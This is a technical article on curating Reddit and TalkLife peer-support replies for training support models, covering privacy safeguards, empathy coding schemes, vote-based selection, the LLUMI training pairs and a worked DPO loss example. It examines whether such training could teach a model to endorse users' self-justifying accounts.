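| Removing names | Alghamdi and colleagues replace usernames and links with placeholders | A search for a sentence from the post can still find its author's account |
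| Excluding deleted posts | Alghamdi and colleagues leave out anything deleted by January 2024 | People delete posts later, after others have copied the dataset |
| Releasing post identifiers instead of text | Chandra and colleagues plan to do this | An identifier leads straight to the post, and an old archive may still hold the text after deletion |
| Withholding raw data | AusReddit offers outside researchers aggregate data | Whoever holds the text can still misuse or leak it, and outsiders can't check what the replies say |
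| Consent at joining | BlueBoard's members agreed to analysis of their posts | Members can't foresee later uses, and refusing may mean going without support |

Anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine, find the thread and open the writer's profile. If other posts there mention a town or a job, a colleague could recognise the writer. Griffiths and colleagues had their members' consent to analyse posts, but published many quotations with only the spelling corrected. They also numbered the participants, so tracing one quotation could identify everything else quoted from that person. Sharma and colleagues altered the examples in their paper to protect the writers. Paraphrasing makes a quotation a little less authentic, but protecting the writer matters more when the post is about self-harm.

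Software that looks for personal details has a similar limitation. Chandra and colleagues ran Microsoft's Presidio over their dataset and found only generic email addresses and helpline numbers. Such a tool can detect a phone number, but it can't detect that the details of a story, such as a birthday dinner at which somebody failed to appear, can identify a family. The sister would recognise the story without a search engine.

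Some safeguards also make the data less useful for judging a model. Alghamdi and colleagues replaced subreddit names with a placeholder, which protects writers slightly but hides which community's norms a reply followed. If a dataset is released as post identifiers, deleted posts will be missing when the next team downloads the text, so two teams may train on different versions of the same dataset. The later version may also contain fewer unpopular replies.

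Reddit requires the companies that license its data to respect users' decisions to delete content, but removing a post from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Pixel Envy asks how anyone could disentangle a deleted post from such a model. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the post, which is expensive for a large company but feasible for a developer with a few thousand examples. Such a developer could check for deletions before every training run and retire the older models.

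A small builder can also ask experienced peer supporters to write replies to invented posts, after telling them that a model will be trained on what they write. These replies could kindly question a poster's self-justifying account, which few replies do on forums that forbid debate. A few hundred might be enough to be useful.

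## Examining what the replies contain

The mix of replies in a training dataset matters at least as much as the dataset's size. A builder can get a rough sense of that mix by reading fifty replies, but needs counts of each type of reply to compare two forums or check what a filter removed. Researchers usually get these counts by labelling a sample of replies under written rules and then training a classifier to label the rest.

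The counts depend heavily on the choice of labels. Most published schemes for labeling peer support cover how warm a reply is or what kind of help it offers. Few cover whether the peer supporter agreed with the seeker's self-description, which a builder needs to know here.

### Scoring empathy with EPITOME

EPITOME, a framework that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers three ways of expressing empathy in a written reply. Each is scored 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, so a reply's total runs from 0 to 6. In their examples below, every reply is to a seeker who is about to have an anxiety attack.

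| Mechanism | What the peer supporter does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Shows an understanding of the seeker's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

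A reply that describes a shared experience can count as a strong interpretation. Replies that contain only advice or only facts score 0, as do abusive ones, so "Try talking to friends" gets the same score as telling the seeker to shut up. This makes sense for a measure of empathy, but it makes the total score unsuitable as a measure of a reply's overall quality.

Eight freelancers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, after training by phone and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. They also highlighted the words that had led them to each label. Their average agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The label counts work out as follows, for 3,081 replies from Reddit and 7,062 from TalkLife:

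| Mechanism | Reddit, weak or strong | Reddit, strong only | TalkLife, weak or strong | TalkLife, strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 34% | 5% | 48% | 7% |
| Interpretations | 47% | 43% | 22% | 19% |
| Explorations | 16% | 12% | 27% | 16% |

Reddit commenters showed an understanding of the seeker's feelings about twice as often as TalkLife members did. Shared-experience replies may explain part of the difference, although the labels don't distinguish "I get these attacks too" from "This must be terrifying". TalkLife members expressed concern more often and asked more questions. About five in six Reddit replies contained no question about the seeker's feelings or experiences. If a seeker writes "I did nothing wrong", a commenter often can't find out what the other person would say without asking.

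### Applying the labels to a whole forum

Sharma and colleagues used the labelled pairs to train a separate classifier for each mechanism. One language model encodes the post, another encodes the reply, and a further step relates the two to predict a level of 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 93%, but accuracy overstates performance when one label dominates. About 84% of the Reddit replies had no exploration, so a program that never detected any would be right about 84% of the time for exploration. Macro-F1, which gives the three levels equal weight however rare they are, ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 out of 1.

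The classifier's errors followed patterns that a builder can look for. It sometimes missed a short "Sorry to hear that!" in front of a list of instructions. It also mislabeled as strong interpretations some attempts to make the seeker's problem sound common, such as "You are not alone". Anyone who runs it on a new forum should label a couple of hundred replies from that forum by hand and compare those labels with the classifier's.

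Across 235,000 TalkLife interactions about mental health, the average total was 1.09 out of 6. The replies are better than this suggests, because a single sentence such as "This must be terrifying" earns only 2, and few people write a reply that expresses sorrow, shows understanding and asks a specific question. The average also varies with the sample. The human labels add up to an average of 1.39 for the TalkLife replies and 1.56 for those from Reddit. Chen and Xu (2021), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Support and Empathy on User Engagement*, trained their own classifier on the Reddit labels and applied it to 200,313 comments in 22 mental-health subreddits. The comments under the median post had an average total of 1.5.

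TalkLife members' emotional reactions declined by 36% over three years, while their interpretations and explorations stayed about the same, so members did not become more empathic with experience. A builder who keeps only replies by long-standing members would therefore probably get slightly less warm ones.

Seekers gave 45% more likes to strong expressions of empathy than to replies with none. But replies with a strong exploration drew 44% fewer likes than replies without one, and 47% more replies. This makes sense, since people tend to answer a question rather than like it. Training a model on likes would therefore steer it away from asking about the facts.

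### What the empathy score leaves out

EPITOME has no label for disagreement and none for accuracy. The seeker who called a flatmate a leech and "did nothing wrong" might get any of these invented replies:

| Reply | EPITOME total | Response to "I did nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel so sad for you. You must be worn out after months of this. Are you dreading going home tonight? You did nothing wrong." | 6 | Endorses it |
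| "I feel so sad for you. You must be worn out after months of this. Are you dreading going home tonight? I do think it was cruel to say it in front of her friends." | 6 | Disputes it |
| "You humiliated her. Apologise, then talk about the bills." | 0 | Disputes it |

A builder who kept only high-scoring replies would keep the first two and discard the last. This would remove the bluntest disagreement, which may be much of the disagreement on a real forum, although the filter wouldn't favour endorsement as such. The score also doesn't depend on whether a factual belief is true. "That must be frightening, and yes, it's definitely bipolar" earns 2 for its first half, whether or not the seeker has bipolar disorder.

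A small change to a reply can raise its score. In a small trial by Sharma and colleagues, three people rewrote replies using suggestions based on EPITOME, and the average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One seeker had complained of getting blamed for everything that day, and the original reply promised a fresh start tomorrow. The rewrite kept that promise but first said sorry that the day had been so bad. The rewrite is kinder, but neither version addresses whether the seeker deserved any of the blame.

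Other schemes would mark the same replies differently. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that helps people change their behaviour, and its codes sort what a counsellor says by whether it fits the method. *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) applied this kind of coding to Reddit replies. According to *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), experts gave each sentence one of fourteen labels. Nine fit the method, including open questions, support and advice with permission. The five that don't are advice without permission, self-disclosure, directing, warning and confronting.

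"I have been there too" counts against a peer supporter in motivational interviewing, while a fuller account of a similar experience gets the highest score for interpretation in EPITOME. Filtering a forum with one scheme would remove replies that would be selected with the other. Both schemes can be reasonable, because a professional counsellor has reasons to keep their own life out of the conversation, whereas seekers often come to a forum to meet someone with the same trouble.

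"Confront" is the closest of these labels to disagreement, but it is used to mark a fault. A gentle "you're not a burden" would probably be labeled "support" or "affirm", so counting "confront" labels would miss most gentle disagreement. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022), a study of volunteer listeners on the support site 7 Cups, began with codes for warning, confronting and raising concern, but its final framework has none of them.

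Counts of the kind of help offered are even less useful here. They don't measure whether replies accept a self-description, since emotional and informational support can each endorse or dispute one. De Choudhury and De grouped their 2013 Reddit comments by shared words and named four of the resulting clusters. They reported 36% emotional comments, 32% prescriptive, 19% instrumental (such as an offer to talk privately) and 13% informational. *Supporters First* (2023) also found more emotional than informational support, across 55 mental-health communities on Reddit.

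Kaveladze's *Exploring the Collective Wisdom of Support Interactions on Mental Health Subreddits* used crowdworkers' ratings of 790 replies to questions on r/Anxiety and r/socialanxiety to train a classifier, then applied it to 12,325 replies. Quality correlated more strongly with informational support (0.62) than with emotional support (0.47), and length was the best single predictor. The raters were not the people who had asked the questions, and they may just have been impressed by long answers. Even so, selecting training replies by empathy alone risks discarding advice that readers value.

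### Advice in top-ranked comments on r/mentalhealth

In *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety*, Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues (2026) studied the top-ranked visible comment on each of 1,065 Reddit posts about depression or anxiety. They collected the data in August and September 2025 from r/mentalhealth, a general support community with volunteer moderators.

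They first separated comments that recommended an action from those that offered only empathy, reassurance or reflection. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did the initial sorting, and the researchers checked every comment it marked as advice. This left 327 records about anxiety and 243 about depression. Some posts are in both groups, so at most 570 of the 1,065 posts had a top comment with concrete advice. In the rest, the top comment apparently offered only comfort, a story or a question.

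| Type of advice | Anxiety posts | Depression posts |
|---|---|---|
| Seek professional or medical help | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Manage emotions or change patterns of thought | 25.8% | 15.0% |
| Deal with other people | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Change behaviour or lifestyle | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| Put yourself first or find a direction in life | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Get help in a crisis or stay safe | 2.5% | 5.0% |

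(The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.) The most common advice is what a cautious doctor might hope for, and it doesn't fit the picture of a community that tells people their own account of themselves is enough.

Takizawa and colleagues then compared the advice with clinical guidelines from Australia and from international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They reported substantial agreement with the guidelines, but they judged 26 subcategories of advice rather than individual comments. They called a subcategory "aligned" if it was consistent with both sets of guidelines. They published no count of sound and unsound comments, and no statistic for how well the judges agreed at this stage.

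In one example, a seeker asked about taking hydroxyzine by day and trazodone at night, and the top comment advised against it because the combination might affect the heartbeat. The researchers filed the comment under "physical safety", which they had matched to guidance on suicide prevention and psychiatric emergencies. That match doesn't establish whether the two drugs are safe together, which is a question for a pharmacist. The safest reading of the result is that popular comments on r/mentalhealth mostly recommend the kinds of things that guidelines recommend.

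Comments agreed less with the guidelines in crises, where they sometimes lacked urgency, and in complicated relationships. I also expect most self-justifying descriptions to appear in posts about relationships, since people usually defend themselves against somebody. Guidelines can't help much with these descriptions. They may contain good advice on leaving an abusive partner, but a commenter can't use them to determine whether this partner is abusive or whether the seeker has left out important details.

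Takizawa and colleagues call these comments "highly endorsed", which may also be an overstatement. They fetched the newest posts first, and a thread a few hours old may have only one or two comments with hardly any votes. If it has only one, that is the top comment by default. They don't report the comments' scores.

### Confirming and disconfirming replies on r/depression

The doctoral thesis *Discussing Mental Health Online* (Walling, 2021) provides the closest thing to a count of disagreement. Walling randomly sampled 250 r/depression posts from dates in April 2018 and January 2019. Two weeks after the posts appeared, he collected all the direct comments on them, whatever their score. The 500 usable comments contained 1,276 "thought units", each the smallest piece of text that expresses a complete idea. Paid graduate students coded each unit as confirming, neutral or disconfirming.

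| Code | What it includes | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Acknowledging the seeker's feelings, agreeing with them, asking for their views | 254 | 20% |
| Neutral | The commenter's own experiences with no link to the seeker's, requests for clarification, remarks unconnected to the seeker's feelings or perspective | 873 | 68% |
| Disconfirming | Denying or rejecting what the seeker expressed, insults | 149 | 12% |

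More than a third of the non-neutral units are disconfirming, and a quarter of the posts received at least one. Only two of the 149 disconfirming units were insults. At first sight, this is a fair amount of disagreement for a forum whose current rules forbid debate.

But the label covers very different kinds of reply. One of Walling's examples, "you shouldn't feel that way", dismisses a feeling. Another is "don't be ashamed", and a third tells the seeker not to get down on themselves because they are surely a great person. In a fourth, a commenter insists that clinical depression is a disease and has little to do with attitude. A reply telling the seeker who hates their flatmate that the insult was cruel would presumably get the same code. Comments with more disconfirming units also tended to contain more esteem support, meaning attempts to make the seeker think better of themselves (a correlation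 of 0.21), and more information and advice (0.19). Both links are weak, but they fit the idea that much of the disagreement was meant to comfort.

"Confirming" is just as broad. It includes both emotional validation, such as "of course you feel that way", and plain agreement with what the seeker said, which may be endorsement. So a builder can't treat the 20% as a rate of endorsement, let alone uncritical validation.

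An earlier version of Walling's scheme, which had no neutral option, shows how far the result depends on the available codes. Coders who applied it to 501 comments judged 172 to be entirely confirming, 40 entirely disconfirming, and the rest somewhere in between, so about two-thirds contained something disconfirming. Once coders could answer "neither" and worked on smaller pieces of text, they chose "neither" for most of the material. One researcher's work on one subreddit could thus support either the claim that two-thirds of replies push back or the claim that only 12% do.

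### Do upvoted replies rarely disagree?

None of the studies described here directly tests a common assumption among people who worry about forum data, that voters reward agreement and upvoted replies therefore seldom contradict the seeker. Takizawa and colleagues examined top-ranked comments but didn't code disagreement. Walling coded something like disagreement but included comments regardless of their votes. The indirect evidence suggests that the assumption holds for some kinds of self-description but not others.

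The assumption looks wrong when seekers describe themselves critically. In one of the top-ranked comments that Takizawa and colleagues give as examples, the commenter told a seeker that they weren't ungrateful, just struggling. In another, an older member asked the seeker not to think they were already too old. Both comments contradict what the seeker had apparently said. Walling's esteem support is similar. These are illustrations, and nobody has counted how common such replies are among upvoted comments. But they show that a reply can dispute a seeker's low opinion of themselves and still rank first, as one would expect if readers vote for kindness.

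Descriptions of a condition are mixed. Another top comment on r/mentalhealth warned that TikTok videos exaggerate mental illness and can lead people to misdiagnose themselves. But on r/OCD, Sun and colleagues found that members usually confirmed a seeker's suspicion that a symptom was OCD.

The published examples show very little about how commenters respond to self-justifying descriptions. One top-ranked comment, under the heading of handling toxic people, advised a seeker to "stop enabling" somebody. The commenter accepted that the other person was the problem, presumably because the seeker had said so. Another suggested that both partners in a relationship had probably grown up feeling invalidated, which spreads the responsibility more evenly. A third told a seeker that relying on other people's approval doesn't work as a way to define yourself, which is a mild criticism but not really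 one of how the seeker had treated anyone. In none of the examples does a commenter plainly tell a seeker that they had behaved badly. But with about one example for each subcategory, such comments could be fairly common and still not appear.

One of Walling's figures is weak evidence of the opposite. Posts that focused on life events or feelings, without linking them to a mental illness, received slightly more disconfirming units (a correlation of 0.16). Those life events would include quarrels with flatmates but also failed exams, and such a small correlation could have many explanations.

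The number of replies that dispute a seeker's self-justifying description also depends on how many posts contain one. In Walling's sample, 44 of the 250 posts contained a request for esteem support, typically a seeker putting themselves down with a line such as "I am the worst". He had no matching category for seekers who defended themselves, and people who write to a depression forum may not do that very often. If they don't, few replies will dispute a self-justifying description, however willing members are to do so, and the scarcity of such replies won't be evidence about norms or votes. The useful figure is the share of replies to self-justifying posts that dispute the seeker's description.

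I would guess that the assumption is wrong for self-criticism and roughly right for self-justification, though I am less sure about self-justification. The forum rules against debate and the readiness to call other people toxic both support that part of the guess, but a few hundred well-chosen threads would be enough to overturn it.

### A short coding scheme

A builder can collect the missing figure in a week or two with a few careful readers. Each coder works through one post and one reply at a time:

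1. Read the post without the reply and copy out its main self-description. Mark this as self-critical, self-justifying or other, which includes self-diagnoses. If there is no self-description, skip the post.
2. Read the reply and mark whether it validates the seeker's feelings, dismisses them or leaves them alone.
3. Mark whether the reply endorses the self-description, questions it, disputes it or doesn't address it.
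4. Mark whether the facts in the post support the self-description, contradict it or are too thin to tell.

The separate marks for feelings and for the self-description prevent the mixture that makes "disconfirming" hard to interpret. "Anyone would feel awful, but one missed dinner isn't everything" validates the feeling and disputes the judgement. In the next table, the two invented seekers from earlier get one reply of each kind:

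| The reply... | Self-critical: "I ruin everything for my family" | Self-justifying: "I did nothing wrong, she'd had it coming" |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | "You probably do let them down." | "You did nothing wrong, get her out of there." |
| Questions | "What did your sister actually say?" | "How did she look when you said it?" |
| Disputes | "One missed dinner isn't everything." | "The bills are her fault. Shaming her in front of her friends was yours." |
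| Doesn't address | "Set an alarm next time." | "Check whose name is on the lease." |

A builder should report the two columns separately and never average them. When checking for uncritical validation, the replies that matter most are those that endorse a seeker's self-justifying description even though the facts contradict it or are too sparse to judge it. A large share of such replies would be a warning sign.

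Coders will disagree about some replies, so it helps to settle a few rules in advance. Advice such as "Get her out of there" counts as endorsement if it only makes sense when the self-description is true, even if the writer never says "you're right". A shared-experience reply such as "I have been there too" doesn't address the self-description unless the writer also passes judgement, as in "mine was a leech as well, and I've never regretted throwing her out". If a seeker makes two claims, coders should mark them separately, because a writer may agree that the flatmate behaved badly but still object to the insult.

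Two people should code perhaps a hundred of the same pairs before dividing up the rest, and they should highlight the words behind each mark, as Sharma and colleagues' coders did. The highlights make disagreements much quicker to resolve. The coders shouldn't see the scores. Once they have finished, the builder can compare the top reply in each thread with a lower one. Both replies answer the same post, so a difference between them can't come from the seeker's story. This comparison would test the assumption about upvoted replies far better than any of the evidence above.

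Finding enough posts takes longer than coding them. If, for example, one post in twenty contained a self-justifying description, finding two hundred would mean searching about four thousand posts. A language model can do the first pass. Takizawa and colleagues put fifty human-labelled examples into the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its answers matched the researchers' on 97 of 100 validation records. However, they asked whether a comment recommends an action, which is easier to judge than whether a seeker is defending themselves. The builder should also read a random batch of the posts the model rejected, to check for any it missed.

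If coders read one reply to each of two hundred such posts and classed 10% as disputing, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. If they found no disputing replies in a hundred, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In a forum with millions of replies, 3% may be enough for a small training set of replies that disagree kindly.

Reassurance can do harm on a forum such as r/OCD, and the scheme has no label for it. A clinician should therefore also check the replies there that dispute self-critical descriptions.

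## Selecting replies by votes

Developers can learn what a forum contains by coding a few hundred replies by hand, but a training set needs thousands of replies and a rule for choosing them. Reddit users have already voted on many comments, so the easiest rule is to keep those with high scores and, for preference pairs, to match them with low-scoring ones.

Developers of general-purpose models have selected replies by votes for years. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes 1.1 million training pairs made from Reddit, in which the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. *WorldPM* (2025) used net votes to pair answers from Reddit, Quora and the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

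### What a score records

Most people who vote on a reply are bystanders, and the person seeking support has only one vote. Reddit also starts each comment's score at 1, according to the documentation for the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), a public collection of 385,000 Reddit preference pairs. A comment with a score of 2 may therefore reflect only one reader's vote.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback on Reddit, treats the score as a sign of a community's approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality. Approval partly reflects agreement. In a survey for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users rated how likely they were to upvote comments on political topics. The average rating was 5.63 for views they shared and 4.93 for views they didn't.

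That gap is modest. Voters are agreeing or disagreeing with the commenter, who may well disagree with the seeker. A voter who thinks the insult to the flatmate was cruel can upvote the reply that tells the seeker so. Votes will count against such a reply only if most voters believe the seeker's account or think it unkind to question it. Both seem likely on a support forum, where readers know only what the seeker has told them.

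The votes a comment receives also depend on when it was posted. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.16 million direct comments on 96,123 posts in 11 mental-health subreddits. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every comment from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy, encouragement and practical suggestions, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. Comments from the first half-hour had lower ratings than those from the next half-hour, but the earlier a comment appeared, the larger its share of the thread's upvotes.

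Early comments would get some of those votes just by being posted first. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation, but they did better in the real data. This is probably because Reddit ranks comments by votes and readers start at the top, so comments that get votes early go on to collect more.

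GPT-4 rated comments with more upvotes slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.08, and 0.07 for empathy alone. The most upvoted comment in a thread averaged 5.63, about the same as the ten most upvoted together. Picking the comment that GPT-4 rated highest would have raised the average to 7.83, but this overstates the benefit because the best of ten or more ratings is always high. GPT-4's ratings also don't measure whether a comment helped the seeker, and a model that rewards encouragement may also reward agreement. All the posts had at least ten direct comments, so the relationship between votes and ratings may differ in an ordinary thread with five.

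Other research gives more support to votes as a measure of quality. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) found that popularity on Reddit and on Hacker News, a technology site, reflected quality more strongly than expected. But Stoddard defined quality as the votes an article would get if equal numbers of people saw every article, which corrects for visibility but still relies on votes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), researchers gave random comments an artificial vote. Excluding the top 1% of scores, comments given an upvote finished only slightly above untouched ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. One extra vote therefore probably doesn't determine a comment's final score. Its position on the page may matter more. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to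 interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

Stanford's dataset partly corrects for timing. It pairs two comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. Suppose the reply "I have been there too" in the birthday thread, with its 14 points, was posted first. Under this rule, a builder would discard every pair it wins, because its head start could explain the higher score. The rule discards a lot of data, and it can't correct for people who upvote a comment because it already has a high score. The dataset also excludes communities where comments rest entirely on personal experience, so none of its 18 subreddits resembles r/depression.

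Votes can also change what people write next. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. People posted more after a noticeable fall in their reputation points, and they kept commenting in the communities where they had lost points. After the score of a strongly worded comment fell below zero, its writer tended to use milder language the next time the same topic came up. If members of support forums react similarly, downvotes may turn some blunt disagreement into the gentle disagreement a model builder wants, but they may also teach people to drop their objections altogether. The study measured how intense the language was, so its results can't distinguish between these two effects.

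### How likes reduce the number of questions

The seeker's reaction is closer to what a model builder needs, but selecting replies by it can also remove useful ones. On TalkLife, where likes come from seekers, replies with strong explorations (specific questions) received 44% fewer likes than replies with no exploration. Sharma and colleagues found such questions in 16.4% of the TalkLife replies they labelled.

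Suppose a builder selects replies in proportion to their likes, and assume that all other replies draw equal numbers of likes. Out of 1,000 replies, 164 contain a strong exploration and 836 don't. If each of the 836 has a weight of 1, each of the 164 has a weight of 0.56:

| | Replies | Weight each | Total weight | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong exploration | 164 | 0.56 | 91.8 | 9.9% |
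| All other replies | 836 | 1.00 | 836.0 | 90.1% |

Selecting replies by votes reduces the share that ask a specific question from about one in six to one in ten. Keeping only the replies that the seeker liked would have the same effect on average. This estimate assumes that replies receive equal likes, which is a simplification because expressions of sympathy and understanding attract extra likes. If sympathetic replies seldom ask questions, the true drop would be larger.

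Selecting replies in proportion to how many answers they received would have the opposite effect. Strong explorations drew 47% more answers, so on the same assumption their share would rise to about 22%.

Only some explorations test the seeker's account. "How did she look when you said it?" can bring out facts that a self-justifying description omits, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" doesn't test the account. Reddit could be better or worse than TalkLife in this respect. Bystanders have little to approve of in a question to the seeker, though a good one may still win votes from readers who wanted to ask it.

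### LLUMI's training pairs

LLUMI, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, is the clearest example of a support model trained on votes. One of its two models drafts a reply to a post, and the other revises a person's draft. Both are meant to help volunteers and forum members write, and are small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, so people's disclosures don't have to go to an outside company.

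The researchers started with about 310,000 r/SuicideWatch pairs and removed comments by the original poster and comments under 20 characters, a limit that excludes "You are not alone". For SFT, they took up to three top comments per post, each with a score of at least 2, and got 42,503 examples. If the scores include the point Reddit automatically gives each comment, some of these examples had only one net upvote.

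They were stricter with preference pairs. The chosen reply came from the top 2% of comments by score and the rejected one from the bottom 15% in the same discussion, with at least 15 points between them. They then added pairs in which the chosen reply was one of the two best human comments and the rejected reply came from their own model after SFT. They don't report how many of the resulting 4,390 pairs contain a model's reply.

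The rules have an unfortunate effect on the birthday thread, where "I have been there too" scored 14, the reply that sympathised and then said that one missed dinner isn't everything scored 3, and "Set an alarm next time" scored −2. The first two would both qualify for SFT. But only the first and last are at least 15 points apart, so they form the only possible pair of human replies. The second reply, which gently disputes the seeker's self-criticism, could be chosen only in one of the added pairs, against text from the researchers' own model.

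A 15-point gap makes it less likely that a couple of stray votes determined the winner, but it also favours busy threads and comments that many people saw. Kim and colleagues do not describe any correction for when a comment was posted, so a model may learn from some pairs to tell early replies from late ones.

Each stage of training made one pass through its data and used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of parameters added to the model, in this case Mistral-7B-Instruct. Every post came with an instruction to write a supportive, empathetic comment and respond "with warmth, validation, and concise support". If the finished model validates users generously, that may be due as much to the instruction as to the votes.

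### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The one for DPO comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). For a single pair it is:

```
loss = −log σ( β × (C − R) )

C = log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ]
R = log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The seeker's post, with any instruction |
| y_w and y_l | The chosen reply and the rejected reply |
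| π(y \| x) | The probability that the model in training gives reply y after post x |
| π_ref(y \| x) | The probability that the frozen copy gives the same reply |
| C and R | How much more probable the chosen and the rejected reply have become since training began, on a logarithmic scale |
| β | A setting that controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
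| log | The natural logarithm |

Training reduces the average loss over all pairs. In the pair from the birthday thread, the chosen reply is "I have been there too" and the rejected one is "Set an alarm next time". At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so C and R are both 0. The loss for this pair is then −log σ(0), which is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

After some training, suppose that C has risen to 6 and R has fallen to −4. The chosen reply is then about 400 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about 55 times less probable. (This sounds drastic, but the chosen reply has 18 words, and each needs to become only about 40% more probable on average.) Kim and colleagues set β to 0.05:

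1. C − R = 6 − (−4) = 10
2. β × 10 = 0.5
3. σ(0.5) = 0.62
4. The loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47

With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.007, and this pair would have little further effect on training. At 0.05, the pair keeps changing the model, so the low setting lets the model move far from the frozen copy.

Each update makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update's strength is proportional to β and to one minus the value in step 3. In this example, this difference has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the strongest updates.

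The loss depends only on the difference between C and R. If C were −5 and R were −15, the loss would again be 0.47, even though both replies had become less probable. In this round, Kim and colleagues added a second loss term that, like SFT, rewards making the chosen reply itself more probable.

### How DPO could teach a model to avoid disagreement

The formula doesn't include the reason one reply was preferred over another. The reply "You humiliated her. Apologise, then talk about the bills" may have lost because it was curt, appeared late or told the seeker they were wrong. Training lowers the probability of the whole reply, and across many pairs the model learns whatever features separate rejected replies from chosen ones.

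A training set might contain 100 pairs of replies to self-justifying posts. In 30 pairs only the rejected reply disputes the seeker's account, in 10 only the chosen reply does, and the other 60 show no such difference. Because the 30 pairs discourage disputing and only 10 encourage it, the model would, other things being equal, learn to dispute such accounts less often, even if voters in most of the 30 threads had objected only to the tone. To separate tone from disagreement, the training set would need pairs in which a kind reply that disagrees beats an equally kind one that agrees, or at least beats a rude one that agrees.

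Self-critical posts could teach a model the opposite, to disagree with the user. If voters like replies such as "you don't ruin anything", more of the chosen replies will contradict the poster, and the model will learn to do the same. Self-criticism is probably far more common than self-justification on a forum for people in crisis, so the votes may mostly teach a model to dispute what users say about themselves. It is an open question whether the model would also dispute "I did nothing wrong" or would instead learn the broader rule of making the user look good.

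Kim and colleagues didn't label disagreement in the chosen or rejected replies, or test whether the finished model accepts self-descriptions. The norms of r/SuicideWatch also discourage judgement, so voters may never have seen some of the harshest disagreement. The effect of the pairs with model-written replies is also unknown, because they train the model on the difference between forum members' wording and its own.

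A builder can check for this before training. Two coders could use the scheme for endorsing, questioning and disputing to label both replies in a few hundred pairs, without knowing which reply was chosen. If replies that dispute self-justifying descriptions are several times as common among the rejected replies as among the chosen ones, the model will probably learn to avoid disputing such descriptions.

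### What the raters preferred

Kim and colleagues recruited 210 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to judge replies in two rounds. Each person rated about eight, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first round compared community comments, replies from GPT-5-nano and replies from LLUMI after its training on votes:

| Statement about the reply | Community | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
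|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy to read | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Shows empathy by acknowledging the post | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Builds connection or warmth | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Offers practical guidance or perspectives | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Avoids harmful, judgmental or risky suggestions | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

Raters scored both models far higher than the community on every statement. The models differed significantly only on readability and practical guidance, where GPT-5-nano did better.

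This is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't show that the votes produced it. The comparison leaves out Mistral before training, which might have scored nearly as well given the same instruction. And if forum comments are this much worse than a model's replies, as the ratings suggest, it is not obvious why imitating the best of them should help.

The ratings also don't show whether a reply was right about the seeker. None of the statements covers this, and the last one could lower the rating of a reply that questions the seeker. "Shaming her in front of her friends was yours" is a judgement, so a rater could fairly mark it down as judgmental, even if they thought it was true and kindly meant.

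### Did the second round move LLUMI away from the forum?

Kim and colleagues then turned those ratings into more training data. They averaged the five ratings for each reply and compared the three replies to each post two at a time, labeling the reply with the higher average as chosen and the other as rejected. After discarding ties and conflicting cases, they trained the model further on the remaining 675 pairs and tested it on different posts.

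Across the five statements, the community replies averaged 2.95, compared with 4.33 for GPT-5-nano and 4.27 for LLUMI. Two of the three comparisons for each post include the community reply, and it must usually have lost. The make-up of the 675 pairs used in the second round is unpublished, but a large share probably train the model to prefer text by a language model over text by a forum member.

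The measurements of style are less clear. On these, formality, hopefulness and repetition run from 0 to 1, and a higher number on the last row means more analytical and less narrative writing:

| Measure | Community | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI after votes | LLUMI after ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 215 | 155 | 239 | 331 |
| Formality | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hopefulness | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
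| Repeated words | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
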